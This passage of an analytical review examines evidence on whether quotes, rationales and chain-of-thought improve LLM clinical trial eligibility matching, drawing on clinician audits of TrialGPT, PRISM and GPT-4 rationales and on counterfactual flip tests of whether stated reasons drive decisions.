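Removing those failures hardly changed the quality of the answers. Macro-F1 went from 0.916 to 0.917 for GPT-5.2, from 0.945 to 0.946 for Gemini and from 0.777 to 0.774 for Claude. So the failed quotes were not a useful sign of a wrong label. Some may have been small copying errors, because the test ignored differences in spacing but not in punctuation or capitalization.

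Many wrong labels came with a valid quote. Claude gave a valid quote in 547 runs, but the label was wrong in 122 of them, and a text search for the quote would not catch these errors. GPT-5.2 made 38 such errors and Gemini made 30.

Some of these errors were unavoidable. For seven trials, the first annotator also chose "metastatic" from the abstract, then changed the label to "both" after the full article showed that patients with earlier disease could join. In such cases, a model can quote the abstract accurately and the quote will still support the wrong label, much as the clinic note of 12 March did in the creatinine example. But these seven trials account for at most 21 of Claude's 122 errors.

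Windisch and colleagues then gave each label and quote to a second model, without the abstract, and asked whether the quote supported the label. Each of the three models judged the output of all three. Windisch and colleagues report that the judges found support for 48.0% to 78.8% of "evidence-bearing predictions", depending on the pair of models.

The denominator in that phrase seems to be wrong. GPT-5.2 gave a quote in 506 runs, but no whole number out of 506 comes to the reported 73.8%, whereas 443 out of 600 does. A denominator of 600 fits all nine reported percentages, which means they include runs where the model abstained and gave no quote to judge. The right-hand column below gives the shares for only the runs that had a quote, assuming the judges never marked an abstention as supported.

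| Model that gave the answer | Runs with a quote | Judged supportive, share of all 600 runs | Judged supportive, share of runs with a quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 506 | 73.8–78.8% | 88–93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 563 | 48.0–59.0% | 51–63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 567 | 67.2–73.5% | 71–78% |

GPT-5.2's low percentage came mostly from abstentions. When it did quote, the judges usually accepted the quote. Gemini answered nearly every time and was usually right, but it often chose a quote that didn't show why. Its quotes also varied more between repeated runs, with an average word overlap of 0.66, versus about 0.90 for the other two models.

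A right answer with a poor quote suggests that the model drew on parts of the abstract it didn't quote. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in newer models, which often quoted only part of the source text that supported a claim. A poor quote makes extra work for reviewers, who can't use it to confirm that the answer is right.

### What filtering costs and gains

A system could keep only the answers whose quotes pass both tests and send the rest to a person. The table shows the results of applying these filters to Claude's runs, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Of the three judges, GPT-5.2 gave the middle macro-F1.

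| Stage | Runs left out of 600 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, answered | 576 | 0.828 |
| Label and quote, answered | 567 | 0.777 |
| Quote passes the exact-match test | 547 | 0.774 |
| Judge accepts the quote | 403 | 0.883 |
| Quote passes both tests | 383 to 403 | Not reported |

Windisch and colleagues don't report how many runs passed both tests, but the number must be at least 383, or about two-thirds. Only 20 of Claude's quotes failed the exact-match test, and 383 runs would remain even if the judge had accepted all 20.

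Filtering Claude's quoted answers with the judge raises macro-F1 by 0.106. Nearly half of that gain only reverses the drop caused by requiring quotes. Compared with asking for only a label, the gain is 0.055, and the system gives 173 fewer answers.

The plain accuracy of the accepted runs isn't reported either, but macro-F1 is a reasonable substitute because the two differ by less than one percentage point for each model among runs with a valid quote. On that basis, about 126 of Claude's 567 answers were wrong, including about 47 of the 403 that the judge accepted and about 79 of the 164 that it rejected. Nearly half of the rejected answers would then be wrong, compared with 22% of all answers, so the judge helps reviewers focus on answers that are more likely to be wrong. If they checked only those, about 12% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

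The same judge didn't help with Gemini. It rejected 269 of Gemini's 557 answers, but by the same estimate only about 4% of the rejected answers were wrong, slightly below the error rate for all of Gemini's answers. Macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.932. A filter on quotes mostly discards correct answers when a model is usually right but quotes badly. Windisch and colleagues' general statement that filtering by support raised macro-F1 doesn't hold for this pair of models.

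Windisch and colleagues conclude that a second model isn't needed as a judge, because each model rejected some of its own quotes. However, the 439 Claude runs that Claude itself accepted had a macro-F1 of 0.856, while the 441 that Gemini accepted had 0.917. The 443 GPT-5.2 runs that GPT-5.2 itself accepted had a macro-F1 of 0.924, while the 444 that Claude accepted had 0.947. In both cases the outside judge accepted about as many answers but apparently fewer errors, as one would expect if a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it checks its answers. Gemini's answers, by contrast, scored best when Gemini judged them. The paper reports no statistical test of these differences, but they are a reason to prefer a judge from another developer.

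### Asking for a reason without a quotation

In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of asking for a written rationale. They used actual patient notes from a public 2018 benchmark with 86 test patients, all with diabetes, and 13 inclusion criteria. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a rationale followed by a decision, then repeated the test without the rationale, and did not ask for a citation in either version.

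Wornow and colleagues describe the effect of including the rationale as slightly negative. That is true of GPT-3.5, whose macro-F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.05 without it, depending on how the prompts divided up the notes and criteria. Removing the rationale from GPT-4's output had effects ranging from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.01. The loss of 0.02 occurred in the arrangement they favour for its low cost.

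A difference of 0.02 is tiny on this benchmark. One criterion requires patients to make their own medical decisions, and only three of the 86 patients did not. GPT-4 misjudged all three in the favoured arrangement. Because macro-F1 weights small and large groups equally, getting one of the three right would have raised the overall score by about 0.02. The experiment therefore shows no clear effect for GPT-4 in either direction. It also can't show an effect on abstention, because the prompt told the models to treat a criterion as not met when the notes were insufficient.

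Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, removed supporting material from a model's training data rather than from its prompt. They had a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, write and answer questions about hospital discharge summaries. It supported each answer with an explanation and the section and exact text that contained the answer. They then trained two copies of a smaller model on 100,000 of the harder questions, one with this supporting material and one without.

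On 1,000 questions that people had checked, the copy trained with support scored 84.6% and the other 83.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. If learning to point to a source also helped a model report when there is none, the difference should be clearest on questions the note couldn't answer, but the results there were mixed. The copy trained with support did slightly better on unanswerable yes-or-no questions (80.4% against 78.9%) and worse on unanswerable numerical ones (85.5% against 89.3%).

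The supporting material seemed to matter more on the 2018 benchmark that Wornow and colleagues used. The copy trained with it did better than the original small model, while the copy trained without it did worse than the original. This is the most favourable result for supporting evidence in these experiments, but the second copy was trained without both the quoted text and the explanation, so either could be responsible for the difference.

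### Step-by-step reasoning on clinical text

Many systems ask for a longer chain of thought, partly on the theory that it improves the answer. *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, a primer for medical users, recommends this as the default and gives trial eligibility as an example. It argues that the explanation helps users verify the label and may also improve performance.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, the largest test on clinical text, found the opposite effect. It compared 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, asking each model once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3, while weaker models tended to lose more. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points. Rewording the prompts didn't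 change the direction of the effect in the four models the researchers retested.

The loss was larger when the reasoning was longer, and smaller when the reasoning used more of the medical concepts in the source text. The second pattern indirectly supports quoting, since a quote keeps the model's attention on what the text contains. But it is only a correlation, and some notes may be easier both to reason about and to answer questions about.

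The same study estimated that, on three tasks with hospital records, GPT-4o's written reasoning contained a hallucination 7.7% of the time, compared with 23% to 28% for three open models. No comparable figure exists for answers without reasoning, because a label alone contains no statements to check for hallucinations. Asking a model for reasons can therefore increase the number of hallucinations people see without increasing the number of wrong decisions.

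Built-in reasoning seems to work differently from reasoning requested in a prompt. Several Qwen3 models in the study have a "thinking" mode in which they reason before they answer. When the prompt asked only for the answer, this mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 33.9 to 40.0 and the 235-billion-parameter model's from about 39.2 to 41.6. Scores in thinking mode fell when the prompt also asked these models to write out their steps. A developer might do better to use a reasoning model and ask it for a short rationale than to ask for a long one.

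Evidence from trial matching is less consistent. In the VERDICT experiments, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* compared a prompt that asks directly for an eligibility decision with one that asks for reasoning about the criteria first. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model | Patient-trial pairs | Direct decision | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 552 | 0.884 | 0.721 |
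| GPT-4o | 552 | 0.769 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o mini | 552 | 0.476 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5 mini | 363 | 0.776 | 0.711 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 363 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 363 | 0.649 | 0.663 |

GPT-4.1 did much better with the direct prompt, while GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better with reasoning. That roughly reverses the pattern in the larger study, where reasoning hurt weaker models most. But the two prompts differed in more than the request for reasoning, and the researchers had optimised the direct one. The benchmarks also don't specify how to handle missing information, so a prompt can score better just because it leads the model to handle it the way the benchmark's labels do.

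Reasoning may be more useful when the model must infer something the text doesn't say. In a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a chain-of-thought prompt raised a model's diagnostic accuracy by five percentage points over a default prompt. Diagnosis requires choosing among explanations for the findings, while many eligibility criteria only require the model to find a fact and compare it with a limit. For those criteria, a long argument adds chances to get either step wrong.

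A model can quote the right result and still misjudge whether it meets the criterion. In *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025) show an example from GPT-4o. The trial required a breathing test result between 40% and 80% of the predicted value. GPT-4o quoted a result of 82%, stated that this was within the range, and answered "met". The researchers use such errors with numbers and dates to argue for a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, but they don't report the same system's results without it.

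A program can also compare a patient's value with the eligibility threshold. Woo and colleagues asked models for a patient's highest creatinine value, or highest HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), and had a simple rule turn the number into yes or no. In all six comparisons they tabulate, from three models and two laboratory tests, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) was 7 to 20 percentage points higher than when the model answered the yes-or-no question directly. The questions were not quite equivalent; for instance, the direct question about HbA1c had an upper limit that the rule ignored. Still, these gains are much larger than any that Windisch and colleagues found for a quote or Wornow and colleagues for a short rationale, and the extracted number is easy to check against the record.

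### Which kind of improvement the evidence supports

None of these experiments fully separates reasoning from citing. That would take four versions of the same prompt: a label alone, a label with a reason, a label with a quote, and a label with both. Windisch and colleagues compared a label alone with a label and a quote, while Wornow and colleagues compared a label alone with a label and a reason. Together, their results suggest that neither a short reason nor a quote improves a capable model's accuracy much, and that either can do some harm.

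If "reducing hallucination" means fewer wrong answers, the case for requiring a quote is weak. Two of the three models Windisch and colleagues tested showed no detectable change in accuracy, and the third became less accurate. The requirement made models abstain more, but only in about 2% of runs. Even if all those abstentions replaced guesses, there would be only slightly fewer unsupported answers, and some abstentions probably replaced correct answers.

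The better-supported benefit is that quotes make answers easier to filter. With Claude, a judge that read only the label and the quote could pick out a group of answers, nearly half of which were wrong. A judge can't do this with a bare label. But the benefit depends on the model, as Gemini's results show. It also comes from checking whether the quote supports the label, since the exact-match test alone removed almost no errors.

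The judges were the same three models that had produced the answers, and nobody checked their verdicts against those of human experts. Windisch and colleagues themselves treat the verdicts as an approximate signal.

Patient records also differ greatly from abstracts, which are short, have one date and usually say something about the patients in the trial. The outdated and contradictory entries in a record would probably make badly chosen quotes more common, and because a record doesn't mention many exclusion criteria, abstentions could rise far above 2%. We can't tell from this experiment whether those abstentions would prevent many hallucinated judgements or mainly send eligible patients to manual review.

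## Clinicians' audits of rationales and citations

Windisch and colleagues used other models to judge whether a quote supported a label. Clinicians can also judge this by comparing a model's rationale with the patient's record. In trial screening, Jin and colleagues had physicians check TrialGPT's explanations and sentence numbers, and Wornow and colleagues had clinicians check GPT-4's rationales. In *PRISM*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2024) had medical professionals check the explanations and citations of a smaller model trained on cancer records.

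These audits tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their error rates are out of date. The audits are still useful for seeing how often a wrong decision comes with a convincing explanation.

### How the audits worked

TrialGPT matches one patient to many trials in three stages. GPT-4 writes up to 32 search keywords from the patient's note, and a search engine uses them to find candidate trials. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this stage kept over 90% of the relevant trials while discarding about 94% of the collection. GPT-4 then judges the patient against each candidate trial, with one request for all the inclusion criteria and another for all the exclusion criteria. For each criterion it writes an explanation, the numbers of the relevant sentences and a label, in that order. The last stage combines the labels into a score for the trial. In the version with the best overall results, the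 score is

score = (share of inclusion criteria met) − (1 if any inclusion criterion is not met) − (1 if any exclusion criterion applies) + relevance + eligibility

The last two terms are GPT-4's overall ratings, based on its output for the individual criteria, and each adds at most 1. One wrong "not included" label can therefore lower a trial's score by as much as meeting every inclusion criterion would raise it.

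The audit tested the middle stage. Jin and colleagues sampled 105 patient-trial pairs from one public collection, covering 53 patients and 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. They left out two other collections so that researchers could use them as independent tests, as they explain in the published *Peer Review File*.

Three physicians received GPT-4's output for every pair. Each rated the explanation as correct, partly correct or incorrect, marked the relevant sentences in the note and chose a label. The majority rating stood. If all three ratings differed, the explanation counted as partly correct, even though one physician had called it incorrect.

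Wornow and colleagues deliberately sampled many wrong decisions. For each of their 13 criteria, they took 20 patients whom GPT-4 had judged correctly and 20 whom it had misjudged, or all the misjudged patients if there were fewer than 20. Of the resulting 486 rationales, at most 260 (20 per criterion) came from correct decisions, so at least 226 came from wrong ones. Two clinicians compared each rationale with the patient's record and used the same three ratings. GPT-4 didn't have to cite anything, so this audit covers rationales but not citations.

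PRISM is a trial-matching system built around OncoLLM, a model with 14 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues used records from a single US cancer centre to train the model on example answers in which annotators explained their decisions and referred to the evidence. PRISM turns each criterion into simple yes-or-no questions, retrieves passages from the patient's notes and arranges them by date. OncoLLM then explains what the question requires, summarises the evidence and answers "yes", "no" or "N/A".

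Medical professionals audited a random sample of these answers. Gupta and colleagues don't give the sample size, but all their percentages fit 190 answers, 143 of them correct. Five authors worked for Triomics, the company behind PRISM, and were mainly responsible for running the experiments and evaluations.

### Ratings of explanations and citations

The table shows the ratings of the explanations. The TrialGPT ratings cover right and wrong decisions together.

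| Audit | Decisions covered | Explanation correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | All | 87.8% | 9.66% | 2.56% |
| Wornow and colleagues | Right decisions | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wornow and colleagues | Wrong decisions | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Right decisions | 90.91% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the two audits that reported separately on correct decisions, about nine in ten explanations for those decisions were fully correct. The audits covered very different models and records, so their close agreement may partly be luck.

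TrialGPT gave 26 incorrect explanations (2.56%). Most were for criteria labeled "not included" or "not excluded", which often require an inference from what the note leaves out. GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes when the note explicitly showed that a patient met an inclusion or exclusion criterion.

Jin and colleagues sorted the 26 cases by cause. Eight were the overcautious "not enough information" answers mentioned earlier. Seven involved overlapping label definitions, mainly confusion between "not enough information" and "not applicable". Four showed a lack of medical knowledge, such as failing to recognise a synonym, and the other seven fitted none of these groups. None of the three named causes involves inventing a fact, so any invented facts must be in the seven unclassified cases or the 98 explanations rated partly correct. Outright hallucination therefore seems to have been rare on these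 short notes.

Wornow and colleagues' clinicians most often noticed different faults. GPT-4 used outdated drugs and laboratory values when several notes mentioned them, misjudged which language a patient spoke, and gave too much or too little weight to signs of heart disease. As in the creatinine example, a text search wouldn't catch an outdated value. This problem is more likely in a record with several notes than in a one-paragraph summary.

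Jin and colleagues compared the sentences GPT-4 cited with those the physicians marked. Precision, the share of cited sentences that were relevant, was 90.1%. Recall, the share of relevant sentences GPT-4 cited, was 87.9%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 88.6%, compared with 86.9% to 91.5% for the physicians.

The comparison with physicians is imperfect. A sentence counted as relevant if any of the three physicians marked it, so a physician could lose points only by missing a sentence that a colleague had marked. GPT-4 could also lose points for choosing irrelevant sentences. However, the physicians saw GPT-4's choices before making their own, which may have raised GPT-4's score.

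A larger limitation is that these figures cover only 405 of the 1,015 pairs. In the other 610, no physician found a relevant sentence in the note. The audit therefore leaves out any irrelevant sentences GPT-4 cited for those pairs. A citation can help a reviewer least in these cases, as explained in the section on silent records.

In the PRISM audit, reviewers rated 86.71% of the citations correct and 6.29% partly correct, which leaves 7% incorrect. These percentages appear to cover only citations for right answers. If the sample was 190 answers, 124 of them (65%) were right and had a fully correct citation. The 65% figure is closer to what a coordinator would experience, because a coordinator doesn't know in advance which answers are right.

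### Correct explanations for wrong decisions

A reviewer who relies on rationales to catch errors needs wrong decisions to come with flawed rationales, but in Wornow and colleagues' study they often didn't. When GPT-4's decision was wrong, clinicians still rated 67% of its rationales correct and another 8% partly correct.

The TrialGPT audit also suggests that most wrong labels had explanations that were at least partly correct. The physicians agreed with 87.3% of GPT-4's labels, which means that about 129 were wrong, but only 26 explanations were incorrect. Even if all 26 accompanied wrong labels, the other 103 wrong labels (80%) had explanations that counted as correct or partly correct. This is close to the 75% in Wornow and colleagues' audit. Jin and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels had incorrect explanations, but they have released the annotations, so other researchers could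 count them.

Many of those 129 errors may have done little harm. Roughly 90 of them concerned exclusion criteria, judging from GPT-4's overall accuracy and its accuracy on inclusion criteria (89.9%) and exclusion criteria (85.9%). On exclusion criteria, GPT-4 mostly confused "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable" with one another, and none of these labels rules a patient out or triggers the penalty in TrialGPT's score. But the confusion matters to a coordinator who has to decide which conditions to ask the patient about.

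An accurate explanation can accompany a wrong decision when the model describes the record correctly but misapplies the criterion, as GPT-4o did with the breathing test result. The model may also miss a second relevant fact. For example, one of Wornow and colleagues' criteria accepted any HbA1c value between 6.5% and 9.5%. If a patient's latest result is 10.1% but an older note gives 8.2%, a model that cites the latest result and answers "not met" describes that result accurately but gives the wrong answer.

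Under this criterion, clinicians and a benchmark can also disagree about the same rationale. The clinicians listed outdated HbA1c values among the common faults, and an old value is usually poor evidence of how well a patient's diabetes is controlled. But an old value can meet a criterion that accepts any value, so some of the rationales that the clinicians marked down may have been acceptable under the benchmark's definition.

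Gupta and colleagues write that PRISM's citations offer a solid way for people to correct the model's mistakes. Their audit doesn't test this, because they report the quality of explanations and citations only for correct answers. About a quarter of the answers were wrong, and assessing the citations for those would show how often a reviewer could have noticed the error.

### What rejecting incorrect rationales would catch

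Suppose a model makes 1,000 eligibility decisions and gets 90% of them right. Suppose also that its rationales follow the percentages from Wornow and colleagues' audit, and that reviewers judge them as the clinicians in that audit did.

| Rating of the rationale | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 801 | 67 | 8% |
| Partly correct | 72 | 8 | 10% |
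| Incorrect | 27 | 25 | 48% |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 10% |

If the reviewers reject every decision with an incorrect rationale, they reject 52. Of these, 25 are errors and 27 are correct decisions with incorrect rationales. The other 75 errors remain among the 948 accepted decisions, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 7.9%.

Nearly half of the 52 decisions with incorrect rationales were wrong, so these cases are worth reviewing, but reviewing only them would miss most of the errors. Including decisions with partly correct rationales would add 80 cases and catch only eight more errors. That 10% error rate is the same as among all decisions, because partly correct rationales were equally common for right and wrong decisions.

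Accuracy affects how useful the flag is. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, the chance that a flagged decision is wrong is

P(wrong | incorrect rationale) = 0.25e / (0.25e + 0.03(1 − e)).

The share of flagged decisions that are actually wrong is 68% for a model with 80% accuracy, 48% at 90% and 30% at 95%. As a model improves, reviewers therefore spend more of their checking time on correct decisions. The flag misses three-quarters of the errors at all three accuracy levels.

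The calculation assumes that a reviewer only checks whether the rationale is accurate. A reviewer who also compares it with the criterion could catch some of the remaining 75 errors, such as a value outside the permitted range. The experiment by Windisch and colleagues gives some support for this. By the earlier estimate, the judge that checked whether Claude's quotes supported its labels caught 63% of the errors. However, it rejected 29% of the answers, compared with 5% for the flag in the calculation, and the tasks differed, so the figures don't establish that one check works better than the other. Still, a screening form should probably ask the reviewer both whether the facts are right and whether they justify the decision.

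### When the benchmark may be wrong

Wornow and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation for decisions counted as wrong despite a correct rationale. The benchmark's label may be faulty, or clinicians may reasonably disagree about the patient. If so, some of the 75 remaining errors should not be counted as errors.

The calculation could change substantially depending on how many of the 67 "wrong" decisions with correct rationales were actually right, so the next table varies that number.

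| Decisions that were actually right | Real errors | Real errors flagged | Real errors missed | Share of real errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 67 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| About half (34) | 66 | 25 | 41 | 38% |
| All 67 | 33 | 25 | 8 | 76% |

In the last row, the model's real accuracy is 96.7%, and rejecting incorrect rationales catches three-quarters of its errors. The reviewers still flag 52 decisions, but 27 of those decisions are correct. So the same audit can make rationales look like a weak safeguard or a fairly good one, depending on how far we trust the labels.

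There are good reasons to doubt some of the benchmark's labels. The two medical experts who assigned them had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.54, well below the agreement between human judges in the studies of citation support. Wornow and colleagues also found that the benchmark's short definitions didn't fully explain how the experts had applied them, so they studied labelled examples from the training data and rewrote the definitions to match. For instance, they instructed GPT-4 to assume that a patient speaks English unless a note states otherwise, and to count any multivitamin as a dietary supplement. With the new definitions, the same model's macro-F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, so some of its earlier "errors" were evidently disagreements about the rules.

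But the last row of the table is probably too generous. The audit covered Wornow and colleagues' best-performing system, which presumably used the improved definitions, so the most obvious disagreements about rules should have been resolved. Correct explanations for wrong labels also seem common in the TrialGPT audit. There, the same physicians rated the explanations and set the labels, and they discussed any case in which all three chose different labels. Faulty physician labels are therefore a less likely cause, though ambiguous label definitions remain a possible one.

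Faulty labels can also hide errors. If the benchmark and GPT-4 made the same mistake about a patient, the decision counted as right. Some of the 27 "right" decisions with incorrect rationales may be such cases, as may an unknown number of the 801 with correct rationales. To settle the question, a new panel of clinicians would have to re-examine the disputed cases without knowing the benchmark's label or the model's answer. Until then, the middle of the table seems a more sensible guess than either end.

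### Newer systems

The TrialGPT audit used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and OncoLLM is based on Qwen-1.5, an open model that is also dated. Current models are much more capable, so their explanations are probably wrong less often. It is harder to guess whether the remaining faulty explanations are easier to spot, because a better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, which would leave mostly subtle ones.

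Suppose a current model gets 97% of decisions right and the 2024 percentages still apply to its rationales. Reviewers would flag about 37 decisions in 1,000, of which seven or eight would be wrong, and about 22 other errors would go unflagged. These figures are only illustrative, because the percentages shouldn't be expected to stay the same, but they show why a high overall score for explanations can't replace a separate audit of the wrong decisions.

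In the 2025 expert review of TrialMatchAI described earlier, just under 1% of explanations were mismatched, while 2.56% of TrialGPT's were incorrect. But Abdallah and colleagues used a different model and a different rating question, so the lower figure doesn't measure progress since TrialGPT.

Some larger evaluations check the final match rather than the reasons for it. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues with a far larger sample than any of the rationale audits, in which oncologists confirmed 17,912 of 23,912 candidate patient-trial pairs (75%). An oncologist can confirm a match that the system reached for a bad reason, and these figures don't show how often that happened.

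Hospitals have started to use or adapt the audited systems. Syed and colleagues adapted TrialGPT to screen real patients. Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, launched PRISM across its health system in January 2026, according to MDLinx's *Inside the shift*. The deployed version analyses structured data as well as notes, whereas the version that Gupta and colleagues tested used only notes. They had named the lack of structured data as a weakness, since laboratory values are often recorded only there. Adding these data may well have improved the answers, but the 2024 audit did not test the version now in use.

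### Audit conditions and screening conditions

The clinicians in these studies had only to rate each rationale, and they knew that some would be wrong. A clinic coordinator has a list of patients to get through and may see dozens of correct rationales before a faulty one. The calculation above assumes that reviewers notice every incorrect rationale that the auditors noticed. If busy staff notice only half of them, they find 12 or 13 of the 100 errors instead of 25.

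The length and consistency of patient records also affect how easily clinicians can check a citation. The notes in the TrialGPT collection are idealised case summaries that average 89 words, so they contain little of the repetition and contradiction found in hospital records. A physician can read such a note in under a minute and be sure that nothing in it contradicts the cited sentence. Wornow and colleagues used real hospital notes, but only two to five per patient. PRISM's main test set drew on about 10,000 notes from 50 patients, or roughly 200 each.

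Experts can't read 200 notes for every question, so their answers, like the model's, can miss evidence. For the PRISM test set, Gupta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to select the relevant passages, which reduced about 800,000 segments to 8,000, and doctors answered the questions from that selection. GPT-3.5 found 94% of the relevant segments, so the doctors didn't see the other 6%. If one of those segments contained a later result that changed the answer, the reference answer would be wrong, and a model that missed the same segment would appear to be right.

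Seeing the model's answer first may also make auditors more lenient. OncoLLM matched the doctors' answers on 63% of the 720 questions in PRISM's main test set, while reviewers in the audit accepted 75.26% of its answers. If both samples contained similar questions, this 12-point gap is too large to be chance. The audited questions may have been easier, but the procedure also differed. Doctors answered the test set questions themselves, while auditors judged whether the model's answer was correct, given its explanation and citations. Many of these questions are debatable, since the two best annotators agreed on only 70% of the 109 questions they shared. On a debatable question, a reviewer may accept whichever answer comes with a reasonable argument.

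The three physicians in Jin and colleagues' study also saw GPT-4's output while they rated the explanations and chose the labels, and all three co-wrote the paper. An audit could reduce the influence of the model's answer by having clinicians choose a label and mark the evidence before they see that answer. It could also include some deliberately altered rationales to measure how many faults the auditors miss.

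None of these audits had a comparison group that made decisions without rationales. They can show how often an explanation agrees with the record, but not whether asking for one prevented an error or whether the stated reason produced the decision. In the *Peer Review File*, a referee raised a related objection to Jin and colleagues' draft, which had claimed that their work supported using AI to empower recruiters rather than replace them. The referee replied that nothing in the manuscript supported this. The published article says more narrowly that the work doesn't justify fully automatic matching without human recruiters.

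## Tests of whether the stated reason drives the decision

Researchers can test whether a stated reason produced a decision by changing the fact it cites and running the model again, as in the earlier example where a creatinine of 1.9 became 1.2. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the September 2026 paper on VERDICT, did this with several thousand edited records. Related studies cover more models but are less informative about eligibility because they used medical exam or general knowledge questions.

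### The flip test

The test starts with patients whom a matching system has rejected. It collects the reasons the system gave, and GPT-5 edits the record as little as possible so that those reasons no longer hold. A second GPT-5 prompt then checks the edit. The new record must remove the stated reasons, leave other relevant facts alone, add no new grounds for rejection and still make medical sense. The test discards records that fail this check, and the original system judges the rest with the same model and prompt. If the stated reasons accounted for the rejection, the answer should change to "eligible". The result is a flip rate:

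flip rate = valid edited records on which the decision changes / all valid edited records

Suppose a trial requires a platelet count of at least 100,000 per microlitre, and a system rejects ten patients for low counts. The editor raises each count above the limit, but in two records it misses a second mention of the low value, so the checker discards those records. The system now accepts five of the remaining eight patients, so its flip rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

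The three unchanged decisions can have different causes. The first patient may also have had chemotherapy last week, which the trial forbids, so the rejection is still right and the original reason was true but incomplete. For the second patient, the system may reject anyone with leukaemia whatever the platelet count, which makes the stated reason irrelevant. The third edit may contain a mistake that the checker missed. All three count against the system in the flip rate, so a low rate shows that the stated reasons don't explain the decisions, but it doesn't show that the model made them up.

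### How often decisions changed

The table shows results for systems in which an LLM makes the judgements without a logic solver. "Reasoning first" and LLMMatch are the two prompts compared earlier; LLMMatch asks directly for a decision. The zero-shot matcher is adapted from Wornow and colleagues' system. The last column gives results corrected for faulty edits, as explained below.

| System | Model | Valid edits | Flip rate | Adjusted flip rate (95% interval) |
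|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | GPT-4.1 | 866 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0–82.3%) |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 599 | 61.1% | 55.3% (41.4–61.4%) |
| Reasoning first | GPT-5 | 602 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56.3–83.7%) |
| LLMMatch, asked what would change its decision | GPT-4.1 | 807 | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1–66.9%) |
| LLMMatch | GPT-4.1 | 464 | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8–67.9%) |
| Zero-shot matcher | GPT-4.1 | 417 | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4–29.7%) |

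Even the best of these systems still rejected about a third of the patients when none of the reasons it had given applied any longer. Asking LLMMatch to list the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its flip rate by only nine percentage points. GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Both models date from 2025, and no comparable figures exist for current ones.

With GPT-4.1, LLMMatch and the zero-shot matcher had the highest F1 scores of the four systems (0.884 and 0.835) and the lowest flip rates. TrialGPT had by far the lowest F1, 0.359, and one of the highest flip rates. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital clearly can't infer from a system's good accuracy that its stated reasons drive its decisions.

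The zero-shot matcher's low rate may partly reflect how it was tested. The researchers gave it a new prompt that separated criteria the record contradicts from criteria the record doesn't mention, and they counted only the first kind as reasons to edit. If the matcher also rejected patients because of missing facts, removing the contradictions alone wouldn't have changed its answer.

### Faulty edits

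Changing exactly one thing in a clinical record is hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had six models write altered versions of clinical cases and judged 672 of the 900 attempts invalid. In 385 of those, the change wasn't enough to alter the correct answer, and in another 175 the model changed more than it needed to. The editor in the flip test had an easier task, because it received a list of facts to change and a second prompt filtered its work. Even so, a clinician who reviewed 118 of the accepted edits judged only 93 (79%) valid.

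The researchers used this review to adjust the flip rates. For each system, the clinician checked seven to ten edits that had changed the decision and seven to ten that hadn't. The adjusted rate is

adjusted rate = (v₁ × F) / (v₁ × F + v₂ × N),

where F and N are the numbers of edits that did and didn't change the decision, and v₁ and v₂ are the shares of each group that the clinician found valid. For the reasoning-first system with GPT-4.1, all eight reviewed edits that changed the decision were valid, but only seven of the ten that left it unchanged were. The other three had failed to remove the stated reason, so the system was right to repeat its answer. The calculation used 281 changed and 151 unchanged decisions, which gives 281 / (281 + 0.7 × 151), or 72.7%. TrialGPT's rate fell because the faulty edits in its sample were all among those that had changed the decision.

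The intervals are wide because so few edits were reviewed, and they are probably still too narrow because the method assumes 100% validity for any group in which every reviewed edit passed. The reasoning-first system also had 1,026 attempted edits, but the benchmark contains only 552 patient-trial pairs, so some pairs probably contributed several edits that aren't independent. When GPT-4.1 did the editing and checking instead of GPT-5, flip rates fell by 7 to 13 points, though the order of the systems stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage, but only the zero-shot matcher's last place is beyond doubt.

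### How VERDICT reaches a decision

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* proposes using a logic solver instead of an LLM to make the decision, so that the stated reason drives it. Its system, VERDICT, uses an LLM only to translate text into formal conditions and to turn the solver's result back into prose.

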